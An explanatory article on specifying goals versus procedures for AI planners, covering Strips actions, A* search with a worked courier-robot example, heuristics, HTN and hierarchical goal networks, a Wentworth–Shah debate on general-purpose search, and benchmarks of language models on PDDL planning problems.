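# Specifying goals and specifying procedures for AI planning systems

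## Goals, procedures and planners

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a machine can work out what to do before acting. A planning system, or planner, takes a description of a situation and of what somebody wants from it, and returns a plan, which is a sequence of actions, possibly with branches, that a robot or program can carry out. The field is almost as old as AI. Geffner and Bonet (2013), in *A Concise Introduction to Models and Methods for Automated Planning*, count the General Problem Solver of 1959 as the first automated planner. Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, list later systems for overhauling electricity turbines, scheduling factory work and ordering the operations of the Voyager spacecraft.

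A person can give an AI planning system a goal or a procedure. A goal is a condition that the result must meet, stated without saying how to meet it. A procedure specifies which actions to take, in what order and under what conditions. For example, "be at the station by noon" is a goal, and "take the number 4 bus, and if it is late, walk" is a procedure.

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) makes the same distinction for descriptions in general. Defining a circle as the set of points at an equal distance from a given point is a state description, as is a blueprint. Explaining how to draw one, by fixing one arm of a compass and rotating the other until it returns to its start, is a process description, as is a recipe. On Simon's account, posing a problem means describing the state that would solve it, and solving it means finding a process that produces that state. A planner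 automates the solving. Its plan can match a written procedure word for word, but the planner worked out the steps instead of a person.

Choosing between goals and procedures raises three questions. How do they differ in what they make a planner do? Must someone write a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) before a planner can search among plans? And why do step-by-step instructions become impractical as problems grow and planners become more capable than the people who instruct them?

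### The parts of a planner

A state describes the situation at one moment, and an action turns one state into another. The planner predicts these changes with a world model. *The Model-based Approach to Autonomous Behavior* (Geffner, 2010) describes the simplest model in common use, in which the planner has full information and every action has exactly one result. For example, a courier robot has to go from S to G. Four two-way roads connect S and G to two other places, A and B.

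| Part of the model | Courier example |
|---|---|
| A finite set of states | at S, at A, at B, at G |
| A known initial state | at S |
| A set of goal states | at G |
| The actions that apply in each state | at S: drive to A, or drive to B |
| A transition function f(a, s), the state that follows action a in state s | f(drive to B, at S) = at B |
| A positive cost for each action | S–A 2 minutes, A–G 5, S–B 4, B–G 1 |

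A solution in this model is a sequence of applicable actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The route S–B–G takes 4 + 1 = 5 minutes, and S–A–G takes 2 + 5 = 7. The route S–A–S–B–G is also a solution, although it returns to S needlessly and takes 9 minutes.

The planner's last two parts are search and a criterion. Search is any process that takes in a problem or goal and returns a plan for it, whether or not it lists whole plans along the way. The criterion is whatever the planner uses to accept or rank plans. A goal test, a yes-or-no check of whether an outcome meets the goal, can serve as the criterion, but the test "is the robot at G?" accepts all three routes. S–B–G ranks first only if someone adds travel time to the criterion. From here on, the courier's planner includes travel time in its criterion, so it returns the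 fastest plan that reaches G.

Many planners describe actions in a format that comes from Strips, an early planning program. As Hendler and colleagues explain it, each action has preconditions that must hold before it can be taken, a list of facts it deletes from the state, and a list of facts it adds. For the drive from B to G, the preconditions are that the robot is at B and that the road is open. The action deletes "at B" and adds "at G". To check a plan, the planner starts from the initial state, tests the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and repeats this for each later action. If the preconditions hold at every step and the goal holds at the end, the plan is a solution. Planning researchers call this check temporal projection.

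### The closed road

Suppose one instructor gives the courier robot the goal "be at G", and another gives it the procedure "S to B, then B to G". While all the roads are open, the robot drives through B and arrives after 5 minutes in both cases, so an observer couldn't tell which instruction it had received.

Then road B–G closes. In the world model, the fact "road B–G is open" becomes false, so the drive from B to G no longer applies. Projection of the procedure now fails at the second step. A search for the goal in the same model returns S–A–G at 7 minutes, without any new instruction.

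If the robot receives news of the closure only after reaching B, the procedure leaves it stuck there. A planner with the goal can search again from B and find the route back through S and A, which takes 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 more minutes, for a total of 15. Replanning has also worked in much harder settings. Geffner reported in 2010 that some of the best planners in competitions on problems with chance outcomes planned as if each action had only one outcome, then replanned whenever a different outcome occurred.

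To recover from the closure, the planner needs a goal, an accurate world model and a search that can use both. If the model does not include the closure, the search will keep returning S–B–G, and the planner will do no better than the procedure.

An instructor could also have put the detour in the procedure by writing "if B–G is closed, go from S to A, then from A to G", and the robot would have arrived in the same 7 minutes. But the instructor would have had to think of the closure and work out the alternative beforehand. The purpose is also unclear from the original procedure. The steps "S to B, then B to G" would suit someone who wants a parcel at G or someone who wants the robot to inspect the surface of road B–G. The detour through A helps only the first person, so a robot given only the two steps has no basis for deciding whether to take it.

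### What the instructor must know

Stating a goal requires knowing what counts as success, while writing a procedure requires knowing how to achieve it. Geffner and Bonet write that a programmer who specifies a machine's behaviour by hand solves the problem "in his head", and the program only expresses the solution. Since no programmer can anticipate every contingency, the resulting systems are often brittle.

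Their example is a small textbook game called the Wumpus world. An agent starts in one corner of a four-by-four grid and has to fetch some gold, without entering a cell that holds a pit or a monster, the wumpus. It cannot see where these are. It senses a breeze next to a pit and a stench next to the wumpus. The goal fits in a few words, and a person can state it with no idea of where the gold lies. A hand-written controller must instead settle what the agent should do after whatever breezes and stenches it has met, in a game with slightly more than 35 million possible states. (General rules can cover many of those states at once, so the programmer need not write 35 million instructions, but somebody still has to find the rules.)

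Plato's *Meno* raises a version of the question of how anybody can recognise a solution without already having it. Simon answered that a state description is enough. The solver tries out processes, works out what state each produces and compares that state with the description. The instructor therefore needs to supply only the test and can leave the planner to find the answer. A good test is sometimes hard to write, because a goal like "keep the customer happy" is harder to check than "be at G".

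Besides the goal, somebody has to supply a model of the actions, the sensors and the starting situation, and the planner has to compute a plan from it. Geffner and Bonet stress that this computation is intractable in the worst case, even with complete information and predictable actions, which means the time it takes can exceed any practical limit. Bonet (2019) notes in *Developing Autonomous Systems in Artificial Intelligence* that hand programming, by contrast, makes knowledge of a particular field easy to express. A dispatcher who has driven the roads for years can just say "go through B", which is a good instruction on a day when nothing is closed.

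The AI pioneer John McCarthy had already compared what the two approaches require in the 1950s. *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) proposed the "advice taker", a program that would solve problems by drawing conclusions from sentences in a formal language. According to a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky, he had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. McCarthy observed that people instruct machines mainly with a sequence of imperative sentences, but instruct humans mainly with declarative sentences that describe the situation, "together with a few imperatives that say what is wanted". His distinction between declarative and imperative sentences therefore doesn't exactly match the distinction between goals and procedures. The goal is one of the few remaining imperatives, and the declarative sentences supply what would now be in a planner's world model.

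He listed advantages of both imperative and declarative sentences. A procedure written in imperatives is already laid out, so the machine carries it out faster, and the machine needs no earlier knowledge. Declarative sentences can draw on earlier knowledge and have logical consequences that the instructor need not spell out. Their meaning depends less on their order, which makes afterthoughts easier to add. Their effect also depends less on the state of the machine, so the instructor can know less about that state.

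McCarthy's worked example is a trip to the airport. The traveller is at a desk at home, the car is also at home, and home and the airport are in the same county. The general rules are that one can walk between places at home and, when in the car, drive between places in the county. The goal is a single formula, want(at(I, airport)). The program must deduce from these premises that walking to the car makes the drive possible and that the drive ends at the airport. The last rule is to do the first action of a program of actions if that program would ultimately bring about something wanted. The conclusion is an imperative, "go from the desk to the car, walking". McCarthy expected a competent machine to already have every premise in memory except the goal and the traveller's present position.

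The advice taker was a design on paper, and McCarthy gave only a tentative account of how the program would select relevant premises from its memory. In the discussion that followed, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel protested, in what he admitted was a slight caricature, against the assumption that a carelessly specified program could manage difficult tasks. The complaint has some force against any instruction by goals, because the model and the search must supply whatever the instructor leaves out. McCarthy's attempt to build the system did produce a lasting tool, the programming language LISP, which he recalled in *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I* had begun as an aid to experiments with the advice taker.

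### Mixed instructions and levels

Most real instructions combine a goal with some procedure, as in "Get to G, but go through B if you can". In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues express this combination in a programming notation, Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve condition s using the set of plans P, and give up if condition f becomes true". For the courier, s could be "at G", P could hold the routes through B and through A, and f could be "no open route to G remains". If s already holds, the agent does nothing. If a plan from P ends while s and f are both false, the agent tries again.

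Their example is a hungry cat that plans to reach food on a table by way of a chair. Someone moves the chair while the cat is on it, so the cat sets off along a shelf instead, finds food there and abandons the rest of its route. In a second version, someone moves the food instead of the chair. The cat carries out every step of its plan, reaches the table and finds nothing to eat. It has completed its plan without achieving its goal, and an agent that stores only the steps cannot detect this. According to Winikoff and colleagues, many platforms for building software agents still treated goals only as triggers for procedures, because lengthy deliberation is a disadvantage in a fast-changing environment. As a result, such an agent could not check whether it had achieved a goal, whether the goal had become impossible or whether two goals conflicted.

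Whether an instruction is a goal or a procedure also depends on which level of the system is considered. Suppose a manager tells a purchasing robot to "visit three suppliers, get a quote from each and order from the cheapest". At the level of purchasing, this is a procedure. For the robot's travel planner, "visit three suppliers" is a goal, which is met if the robot has been to three suppliers by the end of the day. The planner can choose which suppliers to visit, in what order and by which roads. It may return a route that begins "S to B". For the software that steers the robot, that step is also a goal, "be at B", which many different movements of the wheels can achieve.

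Hendler and colleagues call an action primitive if the planner treats it as directly executable. The planner breaks any other action down into further actions until only primitives remain. The designer chooses which actions are primitive. Picking up a block can be one action in a planner's model even though, as Geffner points out, the gripper has to move to the right block, open and close. Similarly, the courier's route planner treats "S to B" as a primitive, but the courier's steering has to solve it as a separate problem.

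The level at which an instruction is given also determines which unexpected events the system can handle. If a road closes while the robot is on its way to the second supplier, the travel planner finds another road and the purchasing procedure continues. If a supplier goes out of business and only two are left in town, the travel planner can't fix the problem and the purchasing procedure fails, even though the manager, who wanted a low price, might gladly have settled for two quotes.

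## How search turns a goal into a plan

The simplest planner uses the goal only to test whether it has finished. It tries every action that applies in the initial state, then every action that applies in each resulting state, and stops when a state passes the goal test. If b actions apply in each state and the shortest plan has n steps, the planner may have to examine about bⁿ sequences. With ten actions per state and a six-step plan, that is about a million sequences. Practical planners avoid most of this work by also using the goal to decide which actions to consider.

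### Working backwards and splitting the goal

An action in the Strips format lists the facts it adds, so a planner can build a plan from the last step to the first by looking for actions that add the facts in the goal. Planning researchers call this regression. The courier's goal is "at G", and only the drives from A to G and from B to G add that fact. If the planner picks the drive from B, that action's preconditions, "at B" and an open road, replace the goal. The road is already open, so the planner only needs an action that adds "at B". The drive from S to B does, and its preconditions hold at the start, so the finished plan is S–B–G.

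On the courier's small map regression saves nothing, because two roads lead out of S and two lead into G. It helps when many of the available actions have nothing to do with the goal. If the courier could also recharge, sound its horn or pick up any of forty parcels, a planner working forwards would have to consider all of these at every place. A planner working backwards would skip them, since none adds "at G" or "at B". If three relevant actions remain at each step instead of ten, the million sequences shrink to 3⁶ = 729. (Some problems favour working forwards, because many actions could achieve the goal but few apply at the start.)

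Many goals have several parts, and a planner can treat each part as a subgoal, but achieving one subgoal can undo another. In a standard example with three blocks, blue sits on red, and green stands beside them on the table. The planner must get red onto green and green onto blue, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. If it starts with "red on green", it moves blue out of the way and puts red on green, but then has to take red off again before it can lift green. If it starts with "green on blue", it can do that immediately, but red is then at the bottom of a pile of three, and green has to come off again before the planner can reach it. The shortest solution interleaves the work on the two subgoals by moving blue to the table, then green onto blue, then red onto green.

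A partial-order planner leaves the order of actions open for as long as possible. It records which action or starting fact supplies each precondition in its unfinished plan, and checks whether any other action could delete that fact before the plan needs it. For example, moving the red block onto the green block deletes the fact "nothing is on green", which must be true to move the green block onto the blue block. The planner therefore puts the green move first, without trying both orders in full.

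The length of a plan is a poor guide to how hard it is to find, because subgoals interfere. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a benchmark of fifty problems whose shortest solutions range from 2 to 63 actions. The long plans for a robot that carries objects in two grippers repeat a simple pattern, while short plans for stacking blocks can require careful reasoning about when to work on each subgoal.

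### A* on the courier's map

Both roads into G are relevant to the courier's goal, so the planner still has to find out which route is faster. A widely used method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* in 1968. For every place s that it reaches, A* computes

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of getting to s from the start and h(s) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost that remains. As Agostinelli (2026), in *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions*, describes the procedure, A* keeps the places it has reached in a queue and repeatedly takes out the one with the lowest total. It then expands that place, which means that it follows every road out of it and adds the places at the other end to the queue, unless it has already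 reached them more cheaply. It stops when the place it takes out is a goal.

Let the courier's estimates be h(S) = 4, h(A) = 4, h(B) = 1 and h(G) = 0. Each could be the number of minutes the robot would need to drive to G in a straight line at full speed.

| Place taken from the queue | Places added | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S, with 0 + 4 = 4 | A, with 2 + 4 = 6; B, with 4 + 1 = 5 | B 5, A 6 |
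| B, with 4 + 1 = 5 | G, with 5 + 0 = 5 | G 5, A 6 |
| G, with 5 + 0 = 5 | none, since G is the goal | A 6 |

The search expands S, then B, and returns S–B–G at a cost of 5 minutes. It never expands A, although the road to A is the shorter of the two roads out of S. According to the estimate, any route through A takes at least 6 minutes, so the planner can dismiss all of them without working out a single one. (The best of them takes 7.)

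This reasoning holds only if the estimates are never too high. The true times to G are 5 minutes from S, 5 from A and 1 from B, so the courier's estimates meet this condition. Planning researchers call such a heuristic admissible. With an admissible heuristic, the total for each place in the queue is a lower limit on the time of every route that continues from there. When G comes out of the queue, its total is the actual travel time, and no remaining route can be faster. If h(B) were 4 instead of 1, the total for B would be 8, and A* would expand A first and return the slower, 7-minute route.

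Estimates can also be too low to be of much use. If they were all zero, A* would still find the fastest route, but it would expand A before B. It would reach G through A at 7 minutes while B was still in the queue at 4. A* stops only when it takes G out of the queue, and before then it would expand B and find the 5-minute route to G.

A planner can also give up the guarantee of an optimal plan in exchange for speed. Agostinelli describes a weighted version of A* that multiplies g(s) by a number below one, so the search relies more on the estimate h(s). It may then finish sooner but return a worse plan. Greedy best-first search ranks states by h(s) alone, which suits users who will accept any valid plan.

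### Where the estimates come from

A general way to obtain a heuristic is to relax the problem by dropping some of its constraints, then use the length of the easier problem's solution as the estimate. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and calculate the straight-line distance to the exit. Removing walls can't make the shortest path longer, so the estimate is never too high. The actual search still respects the walls and uses the straight-line distance only to decide which openings to try first. If the way out begins by leading away from the exit, the planner will try the wrong openings first.

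A program can relax a problem automatically, without help from anyone who understands mazes. *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (2022) counts methods that solve a simplified version of the task among the most successful sources of planning heuristics. One of them, delete relaxation, ignores the list of facts that each action deletes. Suppose the courier robot has to deliver a parcel to G and finish back at S. In the relaxed problem, driving away from S does not delete "at S", so once the robot has driven to G, it counts as being at S, B and G at once. The relaxed solution therefore takes 5 minutes, while the real trip takes 10. The estimate is low, but the program can compute it directly from the Strips description of the actions, without advice from a dispatcher.

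### General-purpose search

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), has asked whether trained neural networks might contain this kind of search. By his definition, general-purpose search must take a fairly broad range of problems or goals and return plans that solve them or score well on them.

This definition leaves open how the search works internally. Wentworth was partly replying to people who pictured search as generating complete plans and discarding the bad ones. A* already works differently, since it rejected the route through A before completing it. Wentworth argues that people mostly plan differently too. Someone who needs groceries may notice that free time is the tightest constraint, find a gap in the calendar, and then choose whichever shop is closest to where they will be. Each of these decisions rules out many plans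 at once, and the exact route and the space in the car can be worked out later. On his account, we tell whether a search has worked by predicting a plan's consequences and comparing them with the goal, but the search need not do this at each step.

Wentworth gives most emphasis to a property he calls retargetability, which means that the same process works on a different goal if somebody supplies one. A route finder, for example, accepts any start and destination, so it can also call itself to solve part of a problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same type of problem with a different destination. Wentworth's definition does not require a search process to solve every problem that anyone could state, which would be computationally infeasible. It also does not include gathering information, correcting the world model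 or carrying out the plan.

He then argues that training favours such a process. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs score well. If a solution uses few parameters, the others can take almost any value without spoiling it, so more of the possible networks contain that solution and training is more likely to find one of them. A network trained on a wide variety of problems must also do well on all of them, and a few general components use fewer parameters than a separate component for each problem. Since solving subproblems is useful nearly everywhere, those components should include one search process that can call itself on any subproblem.

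This argument is about what training ought to produce, and Wentworth illustrates it with the range of jobs people can do, not with a search process found inside a network. His *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* treats retargetable search as an assumption that might fail. The essay proposes finding the search process inside a trained network and replacing its goal with one people have chosen, which would be impossible if the network contained no such process.

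In the comments on that essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted the assumption. He considered it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, a subject people know little about. He also pointed out that search uses a lot of computation compared with heuristics, and that training selects strongly for efficiency. Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be thinking only of guess-and-check, whereas A* is a search that uses heuristics. By the end, Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly contain a search process that calls itself on subproblems, but he still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the domains they trained on, with search in a smaller role.

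### Does a new goal need a new heuristic?

Wentworth and Shah also disagree about how much heuristics depend on the goal, which is easier to test. Wentworth claims that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with trips between many pairs of places. "Find a free slot first" helps a busy person plan a meeting, a holiday or an evening at the cinema, though it is less useful to somebody with plenty of time. He argues that the constraints in an environment, such as physical laws, budgets and working hours, mostly stay the same when the goal changes, so heuristics that come from relaxing those constraints carry over. Shah objected that changing the goal of an A* search requires changing the heuristic too, because A* heuristics are extremely specific to the setting and the goal.

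The courier example partly supports both Shah and Agostinelli. Suppose the robot must now go from S to A, but the planner keeps the old estimates. A* expands S and finds A with a total of 2 + 4 = 6 and B with 4 + 1 = 5. It then expands B and G before it selects A, even though A is adjacent to S. The old estimates direct the search towards G, and they are no longer admissible because h(A) should now be 0. Shah is right about the numbers, but the rule that produced them, "straight-line time to the goal", needs no change. Applied to the new goal, it gives h(A) = 0, and the search goes directly to A. Agostinelli shows this dependence on the goal by writing the heuristic as h(s, g), where s is the state and g is the goal rather than the cost so far.

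Route planning makes heavy use of such rules. In *Computing the Shortest Path*, Goldberg and Harrelson (2004) pick a few reference places on a road map, measure how far everything is from them once, and use the stored distances in A* searches between any two points. Righini, in *Advanced algorithms for the s − t shortest path problem*, stresses that the stored information depends on the map and not on the start or destination. On the courier's map, let S be the only reference place. Its distances are 2 minutes to A, 4 to B and 5 to G. The trip from A to G must then take at least 5 − 2 = 3 minutes, because a quicker one would make G less than 5 minutes from S. If the goal changes from G to A, the planner only has to do new subtractions with the same distances, which show that the trip from B takes at least 4 − 2 = 2 minutes and the trip from G at least 3. If somebody builds a one-minute road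 from A to G, however, the 3-minute limit is wrong and the planner has to measure the distances again.

Stored distances can also give better estimates than a straight line. Wentworth thinks straight-line distance works decently for planning road trips, but the lecture slides *Reach for A∗* (2011) call it "not very good for driving directions". So a heuristic can apply to every destination on a map and still guide the search poorly for most of them.

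The same pattern appears in heuristics learned by a neural network. In Agostinelli's software, the network receives the goal as an input, so a user can change the goal without retraining the network, at least if the new goal resembles the ones it trained on. The network does not take the environment as an input, and *Towards Learning Foundation Models for Heuristic Functions to Solve Pathfinding Problems* (2024) reports that small changes to a domain can require a lot of retraining time.

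The strongest support for Wentworth's claim comes from planning problems that are more varied than finding a route. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked large language models to write heuristics as short computer programs. For each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks, pushing boxes through a maze and delivering packages, a model wrote 25 candidate programs, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training problems. They then used that program for every new problem in the domain, each with its own objects, starting state and goal. Greedy best-first search solved 373 of 720 test problems with DeepSeek R1's programs, 243 with a standard heuristic that works in any domain, and 120 with no guidance. The test problems were far larger than the training problems, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. In a domain about painting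 floor tiles, however, the search solved 4 problems with DeepSeek R1's program and 10 with the standard heuristic.

These experiments varied the goal but not its type. The goal in a tool-collecting domain is always to tighten nuts, and the goal in a block-stacking domain is always an arrangement of blocks. A goal of a different type can make a heuristic useless even if nothing in the environment changes. For example, estimates of how close a chess program is to winning would help it very little if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth's claim holds best for goals that differ in their details, and Shah's objection gets stronger as the goals differ more in type.

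Somebody might also change the goal and leave the old heuristic in place. Corrêa and colleagues point out that their search returns only valid plans, because the language model's program affects how quickly the search finds a plan but not which plans count as valid. In such a planner, an outdated heuristic wastes time or leads to a less efficient plan, but the plan still reaches the new goal. Shah had a less tidy system in mind, in which a trained network considers only ten plans, or even a million, and picks the best. The result then depends mostly on which plans the network came up with. Changing the goal would change the choice among those plans, but none of them might be any good for the new goal.

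### Language models with a formal goal

Large language models are now a test of whether a trained system can plan without a built-in search algorithm. For years they could not do so reliably. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) found that this had changed.

Each model received problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the usual format in the field. One file lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and another gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. The prompt also included two solved problems from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but no procedure for solving the problem. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains, so that the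 answers wouldn't be in the models' training data. Some problems needed plans of several hundred steps. For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners, including two winners from the 2023 International Planning Competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

In another version of the test, every action, object and relation was renamed to a random string. This makes no difference to a conventional planner, but it removes the hints that a language model might take from a word like "drive".

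| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (common baseline planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Gemini solved only 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

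Random names did not entirely rule out help from training data. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original domain from its structure alone, for example working out that a set of meaningless symbols described a box-pushing puzzle. This happened in four of the eight domains. In the other four, its score fell by only 7 problems, from 141 to 134, so recognising a familiar puzzle can't explain most of its success.

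Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether each system could find a valid plan, not whether it could find the shortest one, which is harder. They write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan. A conventional planner also runs on one processor core and often finishes within seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. Language models also don't guarantee that their plans are valid, so somebody has to run the checker.

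Smaller models are more uneven in their ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested openly available models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions apply in a state or what state follows an action. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether any plan could make a certain fact true, or which facts every successful plan has to make true along the way. For the courier, "at A" is such a fact once road B–G closes. Larger model size and longer written reasoning improved answers to the single-step questions, but hardly improved answers to the questions about the whole problem.

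Huang and colleagues also had the models imitate a search algorithm, with one file for states still to explore, one for states already visited and one for dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could run this set-up were no more accurate overall than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. These results don't contradict the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model. They suggest that a model can learn to predict the effects of actions well before it can judge what is reachable, and a planner needs both abilities to avoid dead ends.

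Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 accept a wide range of formal goals and often return plans that achieve them, as Wentworth's definition requires. Their scores do not show whether they contain a single search process that works on any goal. Corrêa and colleagues could read the Gemini models' written reasoning, which mixed general problem-solving with methods for particular domains. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required piles from the bottom up. This method works for any arrangement of blocks with almost no search, but it can take many more moves than necessary because it also takes apart piles that were already correct.

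## How written procedures guide or replace search

People can reduce the search a planner needs by writing methods into it, like Gemini 3.1 Pro's way of stacking blocks. How much search remains depends on how many choices the writer leaves open.

### Scripts, reaction tables and open choices

A fixed script leaves the machine no choices. It lists actions in order, like the courier's "S to B, then B to G", and the machine carries them out. If an action becomes impossible, the script contains no alternative.

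A reaction table pairs situations with actions. The machine looks up its current situation, takes the action beside it, then looks again. This table would get the courier to G:

| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| At S, road B–G open | Drive to B |
| At S, road B–G closed | Drive to A |
| At A | Drive to G |
| At B, road B–G open | Drive to G |
| At B, road B–G closed | Drive to S |

If the robot reaches B and finds the road closed, the table sends it back through S and A, the same 11-minute detour that a planner would find by searching again. The robot doesn't search, because somebody worked out every row beforehand. For most real problems, the table would be far too long to write. The table also has no memory, so it can't describe a round trip from S to G and back. The robot is at S both before and after the trip, and the rows for S would send it off again. To distinguish the two situations,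 the designer would have to add a fact to them, such as "parcel delivered".

A program can instead offer several plans and let the machine choose between them. In CAN, the agent notation of Winikoff and colleagues, each plan has a condition, and the agent may run any plan whose condition is true. If that plan fails, the agent tries another. In their example, a hungry cat's program for finding food is to survey the terrain, find a path and follow it. The rules for finding a path cover only routes of one, two or three jumps, so none would apply if the food were four jumps away. The cat gives up only if there is no food, so it would keep surveying the terrain and failing forever.

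### Breaking a delivery into subtasks

An agent that chooses a plan and acts on it at once may discover too late that it chose badly. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner makes similar choices in its world model before acting, so it can undo a bad one. De Silva (2018), in *HTN Acting*, describes HTN planning as practical and efficient for fields that have "standard operating procedures".

A task is a named activity, such as "deliver the parcel". If the machine can't execute a task directly, the planner looks for a method, a written rule for breaking that task into subtasks. A task network is a collection of tasks with constraints, such as the order of the tasks or facts that must stay true between the end of one task and the start of another. In *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994), the planner picks a task that isn't yet an executable action, replaces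 it with the subtasks from one of that task's methods, and repeats this until only actions remain. It then looks for an order of the actions that meets all the constraints.

Suppose the courier robot is at S, with a parcel to take from S to G, and a dispatcher has written four methods:

- To deliver a parcel from X to Y, go to X, load the parcel, go to Y and unload the parcel.
- To go to X when the robot is already there, do nothing.
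- To go to X when an open road leads straight there, drive to X.
- To go to X when open roads lead there through one other place, drive to that place, then to X.

| Tasks in the network | How the planner got there |
|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel from S to G | The dispatcher gave it this task |
| Go to S, load, go to G, unload | It used the only method for deliveries |
| Load, go to G, unload | The robot is already at S |
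| Load, drive to B, drive to G, unload | Search chose B over A as the stop |

The methods specify that the robot loads before it drives, unloads at the end and makes at most one stop on each trip, but not where it stops. Since the courier's criterion includes travel time, the planner chooses B, which makes the drive 5 minutes instead of 7. If ten actions apply at every step, a planner given only the actions may have to consider 10⁴ = 10,000 four-step sequences, instead of the two that the methods allow.

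The dispatcher can also leave the order of tasks open. Suppose the robot has to take two parcels from S to G. If it must finish the first delivery before starting the second, it drives to G, back to S and to G again, which takes 15 minutes. If the order is open, the planner can interleave the subtasks of the two deliveries, so the robot loads both parcels, drives to G once and unloads both. The second "go to G" then needs no action because the robot is already there, and the driving takes 5 minutes.

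### What methods require and what they rule out

An HTN planner accepts only plans that its methods can produce, even if other plans would reach the same result. Erol and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants to be in New York but has no driving licence. A planner given only the goal might return a plan in which she learns to drive, gets a licence and drives there. If the traveller does not want this plan, she can write a method that permits driving only when she already has a licence.

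Methods can also require a way of acting that the final state does not record. "Have a house" is a goal, and buying a house achieves it. "Build a house" is a task that buying one does not accomplish. A round trip to New York ends where it began, so a test of the final state can't tell whether the traveller went. (Planners can also check constraints on the whole history, but an ordinary goal test does not.)

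HTN methods carry expert knowledge about how to do a job, but not necessarily about which of several acceptable plans is best. In *HTN Planning with Quantitative Preferences via Heuristic Search*, Sohrabi, Baier and McIlraith use the example of arranging travel. The methods break this task into transport, accommodation and local transport, with rules such as booking a flight before paying for it. Two travellers could share these methods and still want different trips, because one prefers direct flights and the other never pays with a certain credit card. Sohrabi and colleagues therefore extended the HTN planner SHOP2 so that users could state preferences separately from the methods. The planner still considers only plans that follow the methods, but ranks them by how well they satisfy the preferences.

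The same restriction can rule out a plan that the instructor would have welcomed. Suppose road B–G closes when the courier robot is at B with the parcel on board. The way to G through S and A has two stops, but the dispatcher's methods cover only trips with one stop or none. The HTN planner therefore finds no plan, although a search over the actions would find that 11-minute route.

The dispatcher could add a method for trips with two stops, then another for three. A more general method would be "to go to X, drive to any neighbouring place, then go to X". It covers every route on any map but doesn't specify which neighbour to choose, so the planner has to search among roads again. Writing methods that are both general and informative takes work. Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues write in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning* that models with this kind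 of advice typically take a lot of human effort to create.

### When a task has no goal

A method can also contain errors that the planner cannot detect. In standard HTN planning, a task is only a name, and its meaning comes entirely from its methods. If the dispatcher's delivery method left out "unload the parcel", the robot would arrive at G with the parcel still on board, and the planner would count the task as done.

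A mistake of this kind affected SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, at the International Planning Competition in 2000. According to *Hierarchical Goal Network Planning* (Shivashankar, Kuter and Nau, 2011), the SHOP team's methods for the card game Freecell contained an error that sometimes made the planner return plans that did not solve the game, and the competition disqualified it. Nau also co-wrote the 1994 definition of HTN planning. The 2011 report notes that those who wrote the definition had considered the loose link between tasks and goals an advantage, because it let HTN planners express more.

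Errors can arise even if every method works on its own. Suppose the goal is "the parcel is at G and the robot is at S", and the dispatcher turns it into two tasks, "return to S" followed by "deliver the parcel". The robot is already at S, so it completes the first task by doing nothing. It then delivers the parcel and ends up at G. Both tasks are complete, but the goal is not achieved because the robot is no longer at S.

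An HTN planner may also leave a good method unused because the method is attached to a task with a different name. A method that delivers ten parcels at once could serve any goal that asks for some or all of those ten, but the planner can use it for such a goal only if somebody has defined a task for that combination of parcels. Ten parcels have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations.

### Hierarchical goal networks

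Shivashankar and colleagues dealt with these problems by replacing the tasks with goals. In a hierarchical goal network (HGN), a method lists its preconditions and a series of subgoals. The planner can use a method if its preconditions hold and its last subgoal makes at least one part of the current goal true without making another part false, so nobody has to label the method with a task name.

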